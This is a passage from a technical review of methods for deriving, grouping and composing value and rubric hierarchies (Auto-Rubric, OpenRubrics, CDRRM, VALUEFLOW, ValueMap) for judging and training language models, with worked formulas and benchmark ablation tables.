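If a set has two unrelated criteria, adding a copy of one of them lowers C from 1.099 to 1.073. The formula divides by n, so each criterion counts for less as the set grows, and the copy adds no new direction to offset this. Adding a third unrelated criterion instead raises C to 1.271, because the new direction more than offsets the larger n.

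The software builds the set greedily, adding whichever remaining criterion raises C the most until the gain falls below 0.002. The whole process ends after two consecutive batches with low gains. On HelpSteer3, the gain became negative in the sixth batch and the process ended after the seventh, with about 60 criteria from 70 preference pairs.

Xie and colleagues conclude that a small set of criteria governs human preferences and that more data would mostly repeat the same criteria. But the formula's value, C, would level off even if people had hundreds of unrelated criteria. With embeddings of length 1 and ε = 0.5, C cannot exceed 1/(2ε²) = 2, no matter how many criteria there are. Sixty unrelated criteria would give a C of 1.936, and the 43rd of them would add less than 0.002.

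The negative gain is better evidence. An unrelated criterion always raises C at least slightly, so the negative gain shows that the new criteria overlapped with the old ones. But the overlap is between sentence embeddings, and sentences about what makes a good answer may have similar embeddings even when they recommend different things.

The formula doesn't use human choices. It gives a criterion a higher score for being unlike the others, whether or not the criterion explains anything beyond its own pair. The hot-sauce principle would probably pass verification on the pair it came from, and it would then score well because its embedding would be far from those of criteria about accuracy or clarity. Xie and colleagues say such details can be useful as concrete anchors from which a judge model reasons by analogy. That might work for a detail with a broader lesson behind it, but the coding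 rate doesn't distinguish such a detail from a useless one.

### From about 60 criteria to five headings

A language model does the final grouping. It receives the selected criteria and a prompt asking it to combine them into at most five headings that are independent of each other and don't conflict, each with several concrete checks. The HelpSteer3 criteria ended up as 20 checks, four under each of these headings:

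- Factual accuracy and consistency with the context
- Strict compliance with the user's requirements
- Clarity and structured presentation
- Comprehensive and coherent coverage
- Fidelity to the narrative and context, for example keeping a character's voice in role-play

The UltraFeedback criteria produced 25 checks under broadly similar headings, except that ethical responsibility took the place of narrative fidelity.

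To reduce about 60 criteria to 20 checks, the language model must have merged, rewritten or dropped many of the criteria. The checks that people read therefore differ from the criteria that passed verification, and the algorithm doesn't verify the new wording on the original pairs. The coding rate calculation may make the result seem precise, but the language model writes the headings in response to a prompt.

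In the drug example, Reply B's admission that it doesn't know the dose fits a check under factual accuracy that a model should state its assumptions or ask for clarification when information is missing. Its advice to see a doctor or pharmacist has no close match among the 20 checks. If one of the 70 pairs had been a similar medical question, a criterion about seeing a professional could have passed verification and survived selection, then been lost at this step when it was merged into a general check about giving the user a recommended action.

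General checks can still catch specific mistakes. In one programming task, the judge without criteria missed that a C++ function returned the wrong type of value. With the hierarchy, it caught the error when checking for strict compliance with requirements, although none of the checks mentions C++. This depends on the judge model's own knowledge of programming, which the hierarchy only prompts it to apply.

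### How much each step adds

Xie and colleagues replaced parts of Auto-Rubric with simpler versions and tested the results on RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, with Qwen3-32B as the judge. In both of these public tests, a judge model has to identify the better answer. RM-Bench concentrates on subtle errors and answers whose style makes them look better than they are.

| Version | RewardBench 2 (%) | RM-Bench (%) |
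|---|---|---|
| Judge without criteria | 75.55 | 85.67 |
| Criteria from a single pass | 79.84 | 86.07 |
| Criteria revised without verification | 81.98 | 85.79 |
| Random selection instead of coding rate | 79.11 | 86.80 |
| Flat list instead of hierarchy | 81.14 | 87.41 |
| Full method | 82.27 | 88.11 |

The coding rate beat random selection by 3.16 points on RewardBench 2, where selection made the largest difference, and by 1.31 points on RM-Bench. It seems useful for trimming a repetitive list, whatever its faults as a measure of human values.

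Verified revision beat a single pass by 2.43 points on RewardBench 2. But the model gained 2.14 of those points when it revised its criteria without finding out whether they had failed. Verification accounts for only the remaining 0.29, which is less than the standard deviation of the full method's score over five complete runs with different data (0.35 points). The case for verification depends on RM-Bench, where revision without it scored slightly worse than a single pass and revision with it scored 2.04 points better. A plausible explanation is that unguided revision makes criteria sound more thorough, which helps less on a test designed to catch judges that are swayed by style.

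The hierarchy added 0.70 points on RM-Bench and 1.13 on RewardBench 2, where it accounts for about a sixth of the full method's 6.72-point improvement over a judge without criteria. If the flat-list version varies as much between runs as the full method does, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. In that case the 1.13-point gain is probably real, but one run of each version is weak evidence for it.

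It is also unclear whether the gain comes from the arrangement. The flat list was probably the set of about 60 criteria before grouping, in which case the two versions differ in length and wording as well as structure. A judge may simply do better with 20 well-written checks than with 60 overlapping ones. Someone could test this by removing the five headings and giving the judge the same 20 checks in random order. Xu and colleagues found small gains from arranging safety principles in a hierarchy, which suggests that removing the headings and shuffling the checks would make little difference.

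Xie and colleagues also ran an older method, Inverse Constitutional AI, with the same judge models, and its flat lists did surprisingly well. With Qwen3-32B, it scored 82.57% on RewardBench 2, slightly above Auto-Rubric's 82.27%. On average over four benchmarks, Auto-Rubric with the HelpSteer3 criteria scored 0.15 to 3.09 points higher for five of the six judge models and 0.98 points lower for the other. Xie and colleagues put more weight on comparisons with trained reward models, and they also used the hierarchy to label data for DPO. But the comparison with Inverse Constitutional AI isolates the effect of the newer extraction steps, which improved scores very little or not at all for some judge models.

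### Filtering by whether the criteria reproduce the choice

Two other projects also check criteria against the rater's choice, but they write a separate list for each prompt and throw away the lists that fail. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows a language model a prompt with its preferred and rejected answers and asks for two kinds of criteria. Hard rules come from explicit requests in the prompt. Principles describe general qualities that separate the preferred answer from the rejected one. For a prompt asking for a vivid character in fewer than two paragraphs, the paragraph limit is a hard rule and original expression is a principle.

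A judge model then ranks the answers using the complete list. With two answers, the researchers keep the list if the judge picks the one originally labeled as better. With more, the judge compares every pair, and the researchers keep the list if at least half of the verdicts match the labels. They then keep only the pairs that the judge got right. They use the remaining data to fine-tune one model that writes criteria for new prompts and a reward model that reads those criteria before picking an answer.

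This second rule can make a poor list look perfect. Four ranked answers form six pairs. A list that gets three of them right does no better than a coin toss, but it meets the threshold. The three pairs it got wrong are then dropped, so the list agrees with every label in the remaining data.

*CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from a team at the University of Science and Technology of China and the delivery company Meituan, adds a step before writing the criteria. A language model first examines each answer separately on dimensions such as factual accuracy and completeness, and must quote the relevant words from the prompt and the answer for every finding. A larger model then compares the two sets of findings and writes a short list of criteria that explains the difference. The researchers keep a list only if a judge model that follows it reproduces the original label. They fine-tune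 a model on these lists to write criteria for new pairs, and test it with both an untrained judge model and a fine-tuned one.

The examination step appears to matter a lot. Averaged over three benchmarks, an untrained judge model scored 85.8% with CDRRM's criteria and 79.0% with criteria from a single prompt, while a judge without criteria scored 76.4%. None of these comparisons removes the filter, so they don't measure its contribution. OpenRubrics likewise attributes a 12.4-point gain over an untrained model that wrote its own criteria to the combination of contrastive generation and filtering.

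Both filters pass or reject a list as a whole, so a list can pass even if some of its criteria contribute nothing. CDRRM found that most examples in existing OpenRubrics-style data had at least seven criteria. Deleting a few at random and retraining the reward model changed its accuracy by at most 0.42 points from a baseline of 95.65%. Someone reading such a list could easily conclude that each criterion influenced the verdict, when many could be removed without any visible effect.

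### What agreement can hide

A list that reproduces a choice may do so for the wrong reason. On the drug pair, a criterion that favours longer replies picks Reply B, and so does one that favours sending the user to a professional, so both pass. Only other pairs can separate them, such as one in which the shorter reply gives the better medical advice. Testing on many pairs does not fully solve the problem, because raters may really have favoured length. *Inverse Constitutional AI* used ordinary AlpacaEval choices to produce constitutions, some of which told the judge to prefer verbose or redundant answers. It warns that a principle can fit the choices without having influenced them, and that quite different constitutions can fit the same choices equally well.

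A criterion can also pass by containing the answer. In one geometry problem from the CDRRM case studies, four equal circles surround a circle of radius 1, and the task is to find their radius. One of the generated criteria requires the correct final value, 1 + √2. It reliably picks the right answer to that problem but reveals nothing about what people value, so it is useless for building a hierarchy. A high rate of agreement doesn't show whether such criteria are present. The OpenRubrics prompt guards against them by forbidding criteria that mention particular facts, names or topics. The CDRRM approach might be reasonable if the aim is only to judge one pair correctly.

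The judge model's own preferences are harder to detect. A judge that would pick Reply B without any criteria will probably also pick it when given a vague or irrelevant list, so the list will pass. This must happen often, given that Qwen3-32B chose correctly on about three-quarters of RewardBench 2 without help. A stricter filter would credit a list only when the judge gets the pair wrong without it and right with it. Another option is to reverse a criterion and see whether the verdict changes. The experiment with reversed AlpacaEval choices ran a similar test on whole datasets, and GPT-3.5's failure there is a reason to run such tests.

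The pairs that a filter throws away may be the most informative ones. If a rater picked Reply A because she wanted a short answer, and the judge model favours cautious medical advice, a list that accurately describes her reason could still fail the filter because the judge gives that reason too little weight. The filter would then remove both the list and her choice. Over a whole dataset, this favours choices that the judge model already tends to agree with, and makes the surviving criteria look more consistent with human judgement than they are. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the filtered OpenRubrics lists may still carry biases from the underlying models and data, especially on subjective or culturally sensitive matters. Publishing the rejected pairs alongside the criteria would let others see whose choices the filter removed.

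## Deciding which values belong under the same heading

In the drug example, Reply B's admission of ignorance could go under honesty or under safety, and someone arranging hundreds of values has to make hundreds of decisions like this. A builder can take the headings from a psychological or moral theory, group values whose written descriptions are similar, ask a language model to sort them, or look at how a model behaves when it applies each one. The choice matters because moving a value to another heading can change how much weight it carries.

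### Headings from psychology and moral philosophy

Theories of value come with ready-made headings, and some have decades of survey research behind them. Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026), in *VALUEFLOW*, combine four theories in a system for measuring and steering the values that language models express:

| Theory | Top level | Levels | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's basic values | Four broad motives | 3 | Self-transcendence, benevolence, caring |
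| Moral Foundations Theory | Six moral intuitions | 2 | Care/harm, kindness |
| Ross's duties | Seven duties | 1 | Fidelity |
| Vasak's human rights | Three "generations" of rights | 3 | Second generation, social rights, right to health |

Schwartz's theory doesn't quite fit a tree, because he arranged values in a circle in which neighbours go together and opposites conflict. A value near the border between two groups therefore belongs to both. Kim and colleagues use a graph for this theory, with hedonism under both openness to change and self-enhancement. Humility and "face" (concern for one's public image) also have two parents each.

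To place a text in a theory's hierarchy, seven language models start at the top and each vote for a branch. A branch wins if it gets at least five votes or leads by at least two, so even a branch with only three votes can win if no other gets more than one. If no branch wins, the models vote again with "neutral" as an option, and a majority for neutral ends the process. People settle any remaining cases. Once a branch is chosen, the process repeats one level down. In their conference slides, Kim and colleagues place stealing bread to save a starving child under benevolence and then under care. The models also vote on whether the text supports or opposes the value it ends up under.

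Kim and colleagues use these labels to train an embedding model called HiVES. General-purpose embeddings can blur related values such as fairness and equality, and HiVES is meant to keep them apart while preserving the levels above them. It learns from a contrastive loss, a formula that pulls matching texts together and pushes the rest away. At each level, two texts match if they share the same path down to that level and take the same side. For a text i and a matching text j, the loss is

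loss = −log( exp(s(i,j)/τ) / Σ exp(s(i,a)/τ) )

Here s is the cosine similarity of two embeddings (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated), the sum runs over every other text a in the batch, and τ is a small constant. Suppose τ is 0.1 and the batch contains one match with a similarity of 0.8 and two other texts with a similarity of 0.5. The loss is then 0.09. If the match were also at 0.5, the loss would be 1.10, and training would pull the two matching texts closer together. The full formula averages this loss over the levels of the hierarchy. Two texts about caring match at all three levels of Schwartz's hierarchy, while a text about caring and one about tolerance match only at the top, so training pulls the first pair together more strongly.

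A second round of training connects the four theories. Kim and colleagues cluster all the texts together, and GPT-4.1 summarises each cluster in a sentence. This produces 274 shared concepts. For example, the concept of helping others links Schwartz's benevolence, the care foundation and Ross's duty of beneficence.

Kim and colleagues compared HiVES with the general embedding model it started from and with another model built for values. HiVES was over 20% better at placing texts closer together when their headings were closer in the hierarchy, and over 50% better at giving higher similarity scores to texts that shared more levels. In both tests, the panel's labels count as correct. An embedding model trained on those labels should reproduce them better than one that wasn't, so the results show that a model can learn these hierarchies, but not that the hierarchies are right.

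### What happens when a prompt asks for a value

The steering tests give more evidence about whether the headings correspond to anything in a model's behaviour. Kim and colleagues gave 500 prompts to ten models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, without training any of them. Each prompt instructed the model to express one of 32 values at one of four strengths, from strongly rejecting it to strongly valuing it.

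When several models rated how well stealing bread for a starving father fits benevolence, their scores ranged from −10 to 10. Models agreed more when they only ranked texts, so to measure the result, Kim and colleagues had a judge model rank each answer among reference texts with known scores. The answer's position in that ranking determined its score on the same scale.

Most models were easier to push towards a value than away from it. Claude 4 Sonnet and Phi-4 barely moved on values such as benevolence, even when prompted to strongly reject them. Grok-4, Gemma 3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GLM-4 moved the most, in both directions.

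Prompts that combined values give more direct evidence about grouping. When a prompt asked for two similar values, their effects roughly added up. Opposed values interfered with each other, and when the prompt told a model to reject both conformity and hedonism, often only one of them fell much. With five values at different strengths, the one with the strongest positive target dominated the answer, and the values the model was supposed to reject mostly moved towards neutral. A strong target for universalism could lower conformity even when the prompt also asked for some conformity.

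These results give the theories some support, because values that the theories treat as neighbours or opposites tended to behave that way in the models. The pattern may partly reflect the models' training data, since descriptions of Schwartz's theory are common and a prompted model can use what it learned about a word. The tests also used prompts, and training a model on one value may affect its other values differently.

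The theories also helped somewhat to predict opinions. Kim and colleagues built value profiles of 22 demographic groups from a small share of each group's survey answers, then prompted three models with the profiles to predict the rest. The better of two profiles raised average accuracy by 1.9 to 4.6 percentage points compared with naming the group alone. One profile used Schwartz's values and the other used Ross's duties, and their average accuracy across the three models was almost the same (58.2% and 58.3%). Ross's duties are a flat list of seven, so the extra levels in Schwartz's theory brought no visible advantage here.

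Some researchers train models on values from a theory. *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026) starts from a person's answers to Schwartz's questionnaire, selects the values relevant to a query, and in one version fine-tunes the answering model with DPO to favour those values. A theory has a clear advantage here because a standard questionnaire already measures its headings in people.

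### Similar wording

Theories of human values leave out much of what matters in an assistant's work. *Values in the Wild*, an Anthropic study, found that practical and epistemic values, such as technical excellence and accuracy, made up over half of the values Claude expressed. Few of the human frameworks it examined had a category for values like logical coherence.

They therefore built their headings from the bottom up. From 700,000 conversations in February 2025, they kept the 308,210 in which Claude's answer depended more on interpretation than on facts. A language model gave the values in each answer short labels such as "patient wellbeing". Human reviewers judged that the labels fitted the conversations 98.8% of the time, but this figure doesn't cover how the researchers later grouped the labels.

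The Anthropic researchers turned the 3,307 values into embeddings and grouped them with k-means clustering. This method starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each item to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its items, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. The researchers used clustering to build each level of the hierarchy, first with 266 groups, then 26, then five headings: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal. They generated names for the groups and corrected them by hand. *Inverse Constitutional AI* also clusters embeddings, but only to remove near-duplicates.

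The lower levels keep distinctions that a single word would hide. Autonomy, for example, appears as a right in "personal autonomy", as a way of working in "team autonomy" and as something with ethical limits in "patient autonomy". In the drug example, Reply B's admission of ignorance would presumably go under the epistemic heading, and its advice to see a pharmacist under the protective one. The distinction between these two headings is easy to understand, and finding it didn't require a theory.

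The drawback is that embeddings of short labels mostly reflect the labels' subject, and two values can concern the same subject but recommend opposite things. For example, rules to acknowledge uncertainty and to avoid needless hedging are both about confidence, and a reader might put both under honesty, but an answer that takes either rule too far will break the other.

### A language model's sorting

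A language model can read a description more closely than an embedding does, and might detect that two rules about confidence conflict. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes Chiu and colleagues' LitmusValues, a taxonomy that uses a language model to assign each value to one of 16 categories based on theories of human values, including Schwartz's. The method therefore combines theory with sorting by a model, as does the voting panel of Kim and colleagues.

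Auto-Rubric gives its language model more freedom by letting it invent the headings. This is convenient, and the headings usually read well. However, a language model can give a plausible reason for grouping two values even if they have nothing in common in practice.

### Training on one value at a time

A developer who trains on a hierarchy would like to know whether strengthening one value under a heading also strengthens the others. Descriptions of the values can't show this, so Liu and colleagues measured it.

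They began with 211 rules that other researchers had extracted from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They dropped rules that a single answer cannot show and rules whose opposite a model would refuse to write, then merged duplicates, which left 66 values. One is "giving honest, constructive feedback on creative work" even when the user hopes for praise. Another is giving substantive medical information with suitable caveats instead of just sending the user to a clinician, which Reply B might fail to do.

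Liu and colleagues took their training data from six public datasets of preference pairs, including HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback. A judge model, Qwen3.6-27B, estimated which answer in each pair better fits each value. The datasets contained enough clear cases for 49 of the 66 values, and each of these got 4,000 pairs not used for any other value. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of the answering model on each value.

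They did this with four open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, two from the Olmo family and two from the Qwen family. They repeated the experiment with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example answers, using 5,000 generated examples for each of the 66 values. In total, they fine-tuned 460 models.

The test used about 11,000 scenarios, each of which sets two values against each other so that the model has to favour one. Every value appears in about 340 of them on average. A judge model scores how far each answer follows the value in question, and the average is the model's alignment with that value, between 0 and 1. If a is the alignment before training and a′ the alignment afterwards, the effect is

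(a′ − a)/(1 − a) if alignment rises or stays the same

(a′ − a)/a if it falls

If a model's alignment with honest feedback rises from 0.60 to 0.70 after training on some other value, the effect is 0.25, because it gained 0.10 of a possible 0.40. If it falls from 0.60 to 0.45, the effect is −0.25, because it lost 0.15 of its original 0.60. An older version of the measure divided both gains and losses by the room left to gain, which made losses from high starting scores look enormous. A fall from 0.95 to 0.65 would score −6 under the older version, compared with about −0.32 under the new one.

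For each base model and training method, the results form a matrix with one row for each of the 49 trained values and one column for each of the 66 tested ones. Training worked as intended, with average effects on the trained value of 0.26 to 0.42, but it also had large side effects. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with DPO, the trained value changed by 0.33 on average, and each of the others changed by an average of 0.18, up or down, which is more than half as much.

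The two values in a scenario support different actions, so a model that moves towards one moves away from the other. The matrix therefore records changes in priority and couldn't show a model improving on every value at once. It also depends heavily on how Qwen3.6-27B interprets the values, because that model labelled the preference pairs, wrote the SFT examples and the scenarios, and did the judging.

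### Which kind of similarity predicts the side effects

Liu and colleagues then asked whether anyone could have predicted the matrix without training the models. They computed the similarity of each pair of values, then compared the ranking of pairs by similarity with their ranking by measured effect. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

The similarity between values' written descriptions had a correlation of 0.05, so it is almost useless for grouping them. The same embedding model did substantially better when applied to a model's example answers for and against each value. The examples seem to contain information about a value that its description leaves out.

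The best methods used activations, the numbers inside a network as it processes text, and reached a correlation of 0.45. One method, persona vectors, has the model write some answers that follow a value and some that go against it. The difference between the average activations for the two sets is a direction that represents the value. The other method, from *Where do LLM values come from?* (2026), uses similar pairs of answers to estimate the direction in which DPO would push the activations. Neither method requires the actual training data. When Liu and colleagues computed the vectors from the real DPO pairs, persona vectors improved only slightly, and the other method got worse.

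A correlation of 0.45 still leaves most of the variation unexplained. The theoretical maximum was 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions but training effects aren't. If training on A strengthens B more than training on B strengthens A, a single similarity score for the pair can't predict both effects accurately. This maximum doesn't account for noise. In an earlier pilot, *May research note* (2026), Liu trained one model on nine rules, and persona vectors predicted the effects with a correlation of 0.32. Results from training a second model on the same rules predicted them with a correlation of about 0.63, which Liu treats as a realistic ceiling.

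In the larger study, the matrices from different models and training methods correlated at 0.76 on average, so training another model is still a much better guide than comparing activations. The argument for using activations is that comparing them takes much less compute.

That average hides a split by training method. Two matrices from the same method correlated at 0.87 to 0.94, even across model families and sizes. A DPO matrix and an SFT matrix correlated at only 0.58 to 0.69, even when they came from the same base model. How values spread seems to depend more on how developers train than on which model they train, so a grouping that suits one method may not suit the other. The two methods also used different data, so it is unclear whether the algorithm or the data explains the difference.

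### ValueMap's four headings

To turn similarities into headings, Liu and colleagues developed a procedure called ValueMap. They took the 266 first-level groups from *Values in the Wild*, computed a persona vector for each in a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model, and clustered the vectors with a relative of k-means. The result was four headings:

- Attunement covers healthy relationships and the user's emotional growth.
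- Rigor covers careful reasoning, objectivity and doing a task well.
- Stewardship covers the long-term welfare of society and of third parties.
- Integrity covers professional norms and intellectual honesty.

Reply B's admission of ignorance and its advice to see a pharmacist might both go under integrity here, the first as intellectual honesty and the second as good professional practice.

Liu and colleagues compared ValueMap with the two older taxonomies on how well each one sorts the 49 trained values into groups with similar effects. Two values are close if their rows in the matrix are alike, meaning that training on them changes the model in similar ways. The silhouette score compares a value's average distance to the others under its heading with its average distance to those under the nearest other heading. If these distances are 0.4 and 0.5, the score is (0.5 − 0.4)/0.5 = 0.2. A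 negative score means the value is closer to the values under another heading than to those under its own.

Average silhouette scores are hard to compare between taxonomies with different numbers of headings. The adjusted silhouette is therefore based on a comparison with 2,000 random groupings that have the same group sizes. It is the number of standard deviations by which the taxonomy's average score exceeds the random groupings' mean.

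| Taxonomy | Basis for the headings | Adjusted silhouette | Random groupings that would do as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values in the Wild | Similar descriptions | 0.95 | About 17% |
| LitmusValues | A language model's sorting into theory-based categories | 1.62 | About 5% |
| ValueMap | Activations when the model applies the values | 2.61 | About 0.5% |

The last column is a rough conversion that assumes the random scores follow a bell curve. By this measure, the headings from *Values in the Wild* are hardly better than chance at grouping values that have similar effects in training. They were meant to describe what Claude says, and this result doesn't count against them for that purpose. LitmusValues does better, but it combines a theory with a language model's judgement, and nobody can tell which of the two is responsible. ValueMap had the highest combined score, although its score for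 the larger Olmo model trained with DPO was almost the same as that of LitmusValues (2.15 and 2.12).

ValueMap's headings are less stable than its scores suggest. Liu and colleagues repeated the procedure with Qwen3-8B, and the two sets of headings scored 0.24 on a scale where identical groupings score 1 and unrelated ones about 0. Yet the similarities between values that underlie the headings correlated at 0.82 between the two models. Both models mostly place the same values close together, but many values probably lie between groups, where a small change in distance is enough to move them to another heading. Builders may do better to keep the similarities, or to use a graph instead of a tree.

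### Do values that fit together hold up better?

Grouping values well might also make a trained model harder to push away from the values it was trained on. To test this, Liu and colleagues drew 64 sets of six values from the 49 and trained Qwen3-8B on each set with DPO, using 2,000 preference pairs per value. They defined a set's coherence as the average similarity across its 15 pairs of values.

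The researchers then insert a reply into the conversation as though the model had written it. In one scenario, a gardener in Charlotte who has just heard a frost warning demands a definite yes or no about pruning her roses. The inserted reply confidently recommends light pruning and tells her she needn't consult a local expert. She then asks to hear more. A robust model returns to the values it learned, while a weaker one continues in the manner of the inserted reply.

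Sets of values that were more coherent according to persona vectors tended to produce more robust models, with a correlation of 0.43. When coherence was measured from descriptions instead, the correlation was 0.12, which was not statistically significant. On two other measures of robustness, the correlations were 0.58 and 0.62 for persona vectors and 0.14 and 0.10 for descriptions.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to descriptions. Liu and colleagues chose the 64 sets to cover a wide range of coherence as measured by persona vectors, but didn't do the same for coherence as measured by descriptions. A measure that varies little across the sets is less likely to show a correlation, so the result is good evidence for persona vectors but weaker evidence against descriptions.

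A more coherent set of values is also not always better. Six values that always lead to the same answer would be very coherent, but a developer who wants both honest and considerate replies has to include values that sometimes conflict. The coherence measure is more useful as a warning that a particular combination may fail under pressure.

The 64 sets were drawn at random, not taken from ValueMap's headings, so the experiment doesn't show that training on those headings makes a model more robust. Liu and colleagues leave the use of ValueMap in more realistic training to future work, and nobody seems to have published a model trained on a ValueMap hierarchy. It would take fairly little compute to train a model on one or two values from each heading and test whether it also adopts the others. Until someone tries this, builders should assume that headings that make sense to readers may be a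 poor guide to how training on one value affects others. They can still use such headings to explain a hierarchy, but they need to test each value separately after training.

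## Turning the hierarchy into a training signal

A hierarchy can't be used to train a model until a composition rule combines the results of its checks into one decision per pair of answers or one score per answer. Changing the rule can reverse the decision even if every result stays the same.

### Four composition rules

A majority rule picks the answer that passes more checks. A priority order ranks the headings, compares the answers on the first, and moves to the next only if they tie. A weighted sum gives each check a weight for its importance and scores each answer by adding the weights of the checks it passes. With judge's discretion, a judge model reads both answers and the whole hierarchy, then picks a winner without a formula.

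In the prescribed drug example, Reply A passes the three clarity checks, and Reply B passes the honesty check and the safety check. The rules that use a formula give these results:

| Rule | Reply A | Reply B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, counting checks equally | 3 checks | 2 checks | A |
| Majority, counting headings equally | 1 heading | 2 headings | B |
| Priority order, safety first | Fails the safety check | Passes it | B |
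| Weighted sum, with 1 for each clarity check, 2 for honesty and 3 for safety | 3 | 5 | B |

Most raters picked B. Counting checks gets this pair wrong because clarity happens to have the most checks. Counting headings avoids that problem but makes the result depend on how the builder groups the checks. If the builder had put the admission of ignorance under safety, only two headings would remain, each reply would win one, and the replies would tie.

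A priority order suits values that a developer doesn't want to trade away. But a trivial difference under the top heading overrides everything below it. If a user asks how long to boil an egg, a reply with a needless warning about hot water could beat a better reply without one. The rule works best when the top checks are few and narrow, so that most pairs tie on them and the lower headings determine the winner.

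A weighted sum allows compromise, but someone has to choose the weights. If each clarity check counts for 1 and the honesty and safety checks share a higher weight, B wins only if that weight is above 1.5. The written values don't imply any particular weight. A developer could fit the weights to human choices, but that would bring back some of the numerical training that the hierarchy was supposed to replace.

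Leaving the trade-offs to the judge's discretion requires no weights. In Auto-Rubric, Xie and colleagues give the judge the criteria and have it rank the answers without ties, but they set no order among the headings. One of the 20 checks puts explicit constraints above stylistic preferences, but otherwise the judge decides how to weigh the criteria. People can read what the judge is supposed to consider, but not how it trades one value against another, which is often what they disagree about.

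### Labelling pairs for DPO

One way to train on a hierarchy is to have a judge model use it to label preference pairs, then run DPO on the labels, much as Bell and colleagues did with their grounded constitution. For the drug pair, the label would record only that B beat A, so DPO would not use the five verdicts. If the judge had counted the checks each answer passed, the label would favour A, and training would push the answering model towards telling users in two short sentences that they can stop taking their medicine.

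Xie and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They took prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and had a judge label pairs of answers using the hierarchy from HelpSteer3. They then trained Qwen on those labels and tested it on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval, where a judge model compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. Both tests also report a win rate that corrects for length, and Arena-Hard's corrects for formatting as well.

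| Source of the DPO labels | Arena-Hard (%) | Style-controlled (%) | AlpacaEval (%) | Length-controlled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 51.3 | 42.8 | 33.5 | 36.2 |
| Skywork, a trained reward model | 55.1 | 50.3 | 44.8 | 41.5 |
| RLCF, a checklist for each prompt | 54.6 | 48.4 | 36.2 | 37.1 |
| Auto-Rubric hierarchy | 54.2 | 57.0 | 42.8 | 42.2 |

The Skywork labels did slightly better on both tests without the corrections, but the hierarchy's labels did better with them, by 6.7 points on Arena-Hard and 0.7 on AlpacaEval. Xie and colleagues conclude that the model learned to write at length from Skywork's labels, while the hierarchy's explicit checks for clarity and conciseness improved the quality of its answers.

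The AlpacaEval figures fit this explanation less well. Correcting for length raised the starting model's score by 2.7 points but lowered the score of the model trained on the hierarchy's labels by 0.6. The correction generally helps models that write short answers, so the hierarchy's labels probably made the answers longer too, though by less than Skywork's labels did.

The Arena-Hard result is also unusual. Style control raised the score of the version trained on the hierarchy's labels by 2.8 points, but lowered the scores of the starting model and every other trained version by 3.4 to 8.5 points. The difference could be real, but Xie and colleagues copied all the other results from an earlier paper by Viswanathan and colleagues, so differences in training or testing might explain some of the gap. Xie and colleagues do not report the most useful comparison, in which the same judge would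 label the same pairs without the hierarchy. This would show how much of the improvement came from the written criteria and how much from the judge's own ability.

### Rewarding the winner

The other way is to use the judge's verdicts as a reward while the model trains. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (May 2026) does this for models that generate or edit images. It starts with about 100 preference pairs from a dataset of images made by GPT-4o. A vision-language model, which can read images as well as text, writes five candidate sets of criteria for each pair, then verifies and revises them much as Auto-Rubric does. About 87% pass at the first attempt, and fewer than 4% never pass. A language model then merges the sets that passed into one hierarchy for each task. The image generation hierarchy has ten headings, including realistic lighting, plausible anatomy and legible text, with four checks under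 each.

During training, the image model generates two images for the same prompt. The judge receives both images and the hierarchy, then picks one. The winner gets a reward of +1.0 and the loser gets −0.1. Reinforcement learning then makes images like the winner more likely. The judge's weights never change, and the method doesn't train a separate reward model.

The reward reduces the many dimensions of human preference to a single verdict, even though the paper argues that a reward should preserve them. An image that wins under all ten headings earns the same +1.0 as one that barely wins overall, and the image model isn't told which heading decided the result. The argument for a single verdict is reasonable, since separate scores can miss how the criteria depend on each other. But the experiments don't test summed scores, so they can't show which approach trains a better model.

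They do include a version in which the judge has no hierarchy. These are the results with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge:

| Test | Before training | Judge without hierarchy | Judge with hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval (correct objects and attributes) | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| DPG-Bench (long, detailed prompts) | 83.84 | 85.02 | 85.76 |
| TIIF (following instructions) | 71.09 | 75.69 | 76.85 |
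| GEdit-Bench (image editing) | 7.54 | 7.79 | 7.85 |
| ImgEdit (image editing) | 4.35 | 4.39 | 4.43 |

The first three rows are for FLUX.1-dev, an open image generator, and the last two are for Qwen-Image-Edit-2509. The score on GenEval rose by 0.14, of which 0.11 came from training with a judge that had no hierarchy and 0.03, or about a fifth, came from adding the hierarchy. The hierarchy's share of the improvement was similar on TIIF and larger on DPG-Bench. For BAGEL, another image generator, the hierarchy accounted for half of the improvement on GenEval. BAGEL's score rose from 0.82 to 0.87 without the hierarchy and to 0.92 with it.

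The hierarchy helped on every test with all three judge models, so the effect is probably real. But the choice of judge often mattered more. FLUX.1-dev scored 0.77 on GenEval when trained with Gemini as the judge and no hierarchy, but only 0.74 with the much smaller Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge, even with Qwen's own hierarchy.

The judge's verdicts are also noisier than a reward of +1.0 suggests. On a large set of human choices between images, Gemini with the hierarchy agreed with people 92.2% of the time when the images were in their original order, but only 64.4% of the time when the researchers swapped them. It therefore changed its verdict on at least 27.8% of the pairs. In training, both images come from the same model, so a preference for the first position wouldn't favour any particular kind of image, but it would still waste many comparisons by rewarding an image for its position. Adding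 a fixed set of human-chosen examples to the prompt that generates the criteria cut the gap between the two orders to 8.9 points, a far larger reduction than the hierarchy achieved without them.

### An overall score first

An older method builds two levels into the reward itself. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ALARM*, begin with an overall score from a trained reward model, UltraRM-13B. They add a score for a specific aspect, such as factual accuracy, only if the overall score is high enough. Leaving out an adjustable weight on the overall score, the rule for one aspect score is

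reward = h, if h is below t

reward = h + sigmoid(a), if h is t or more

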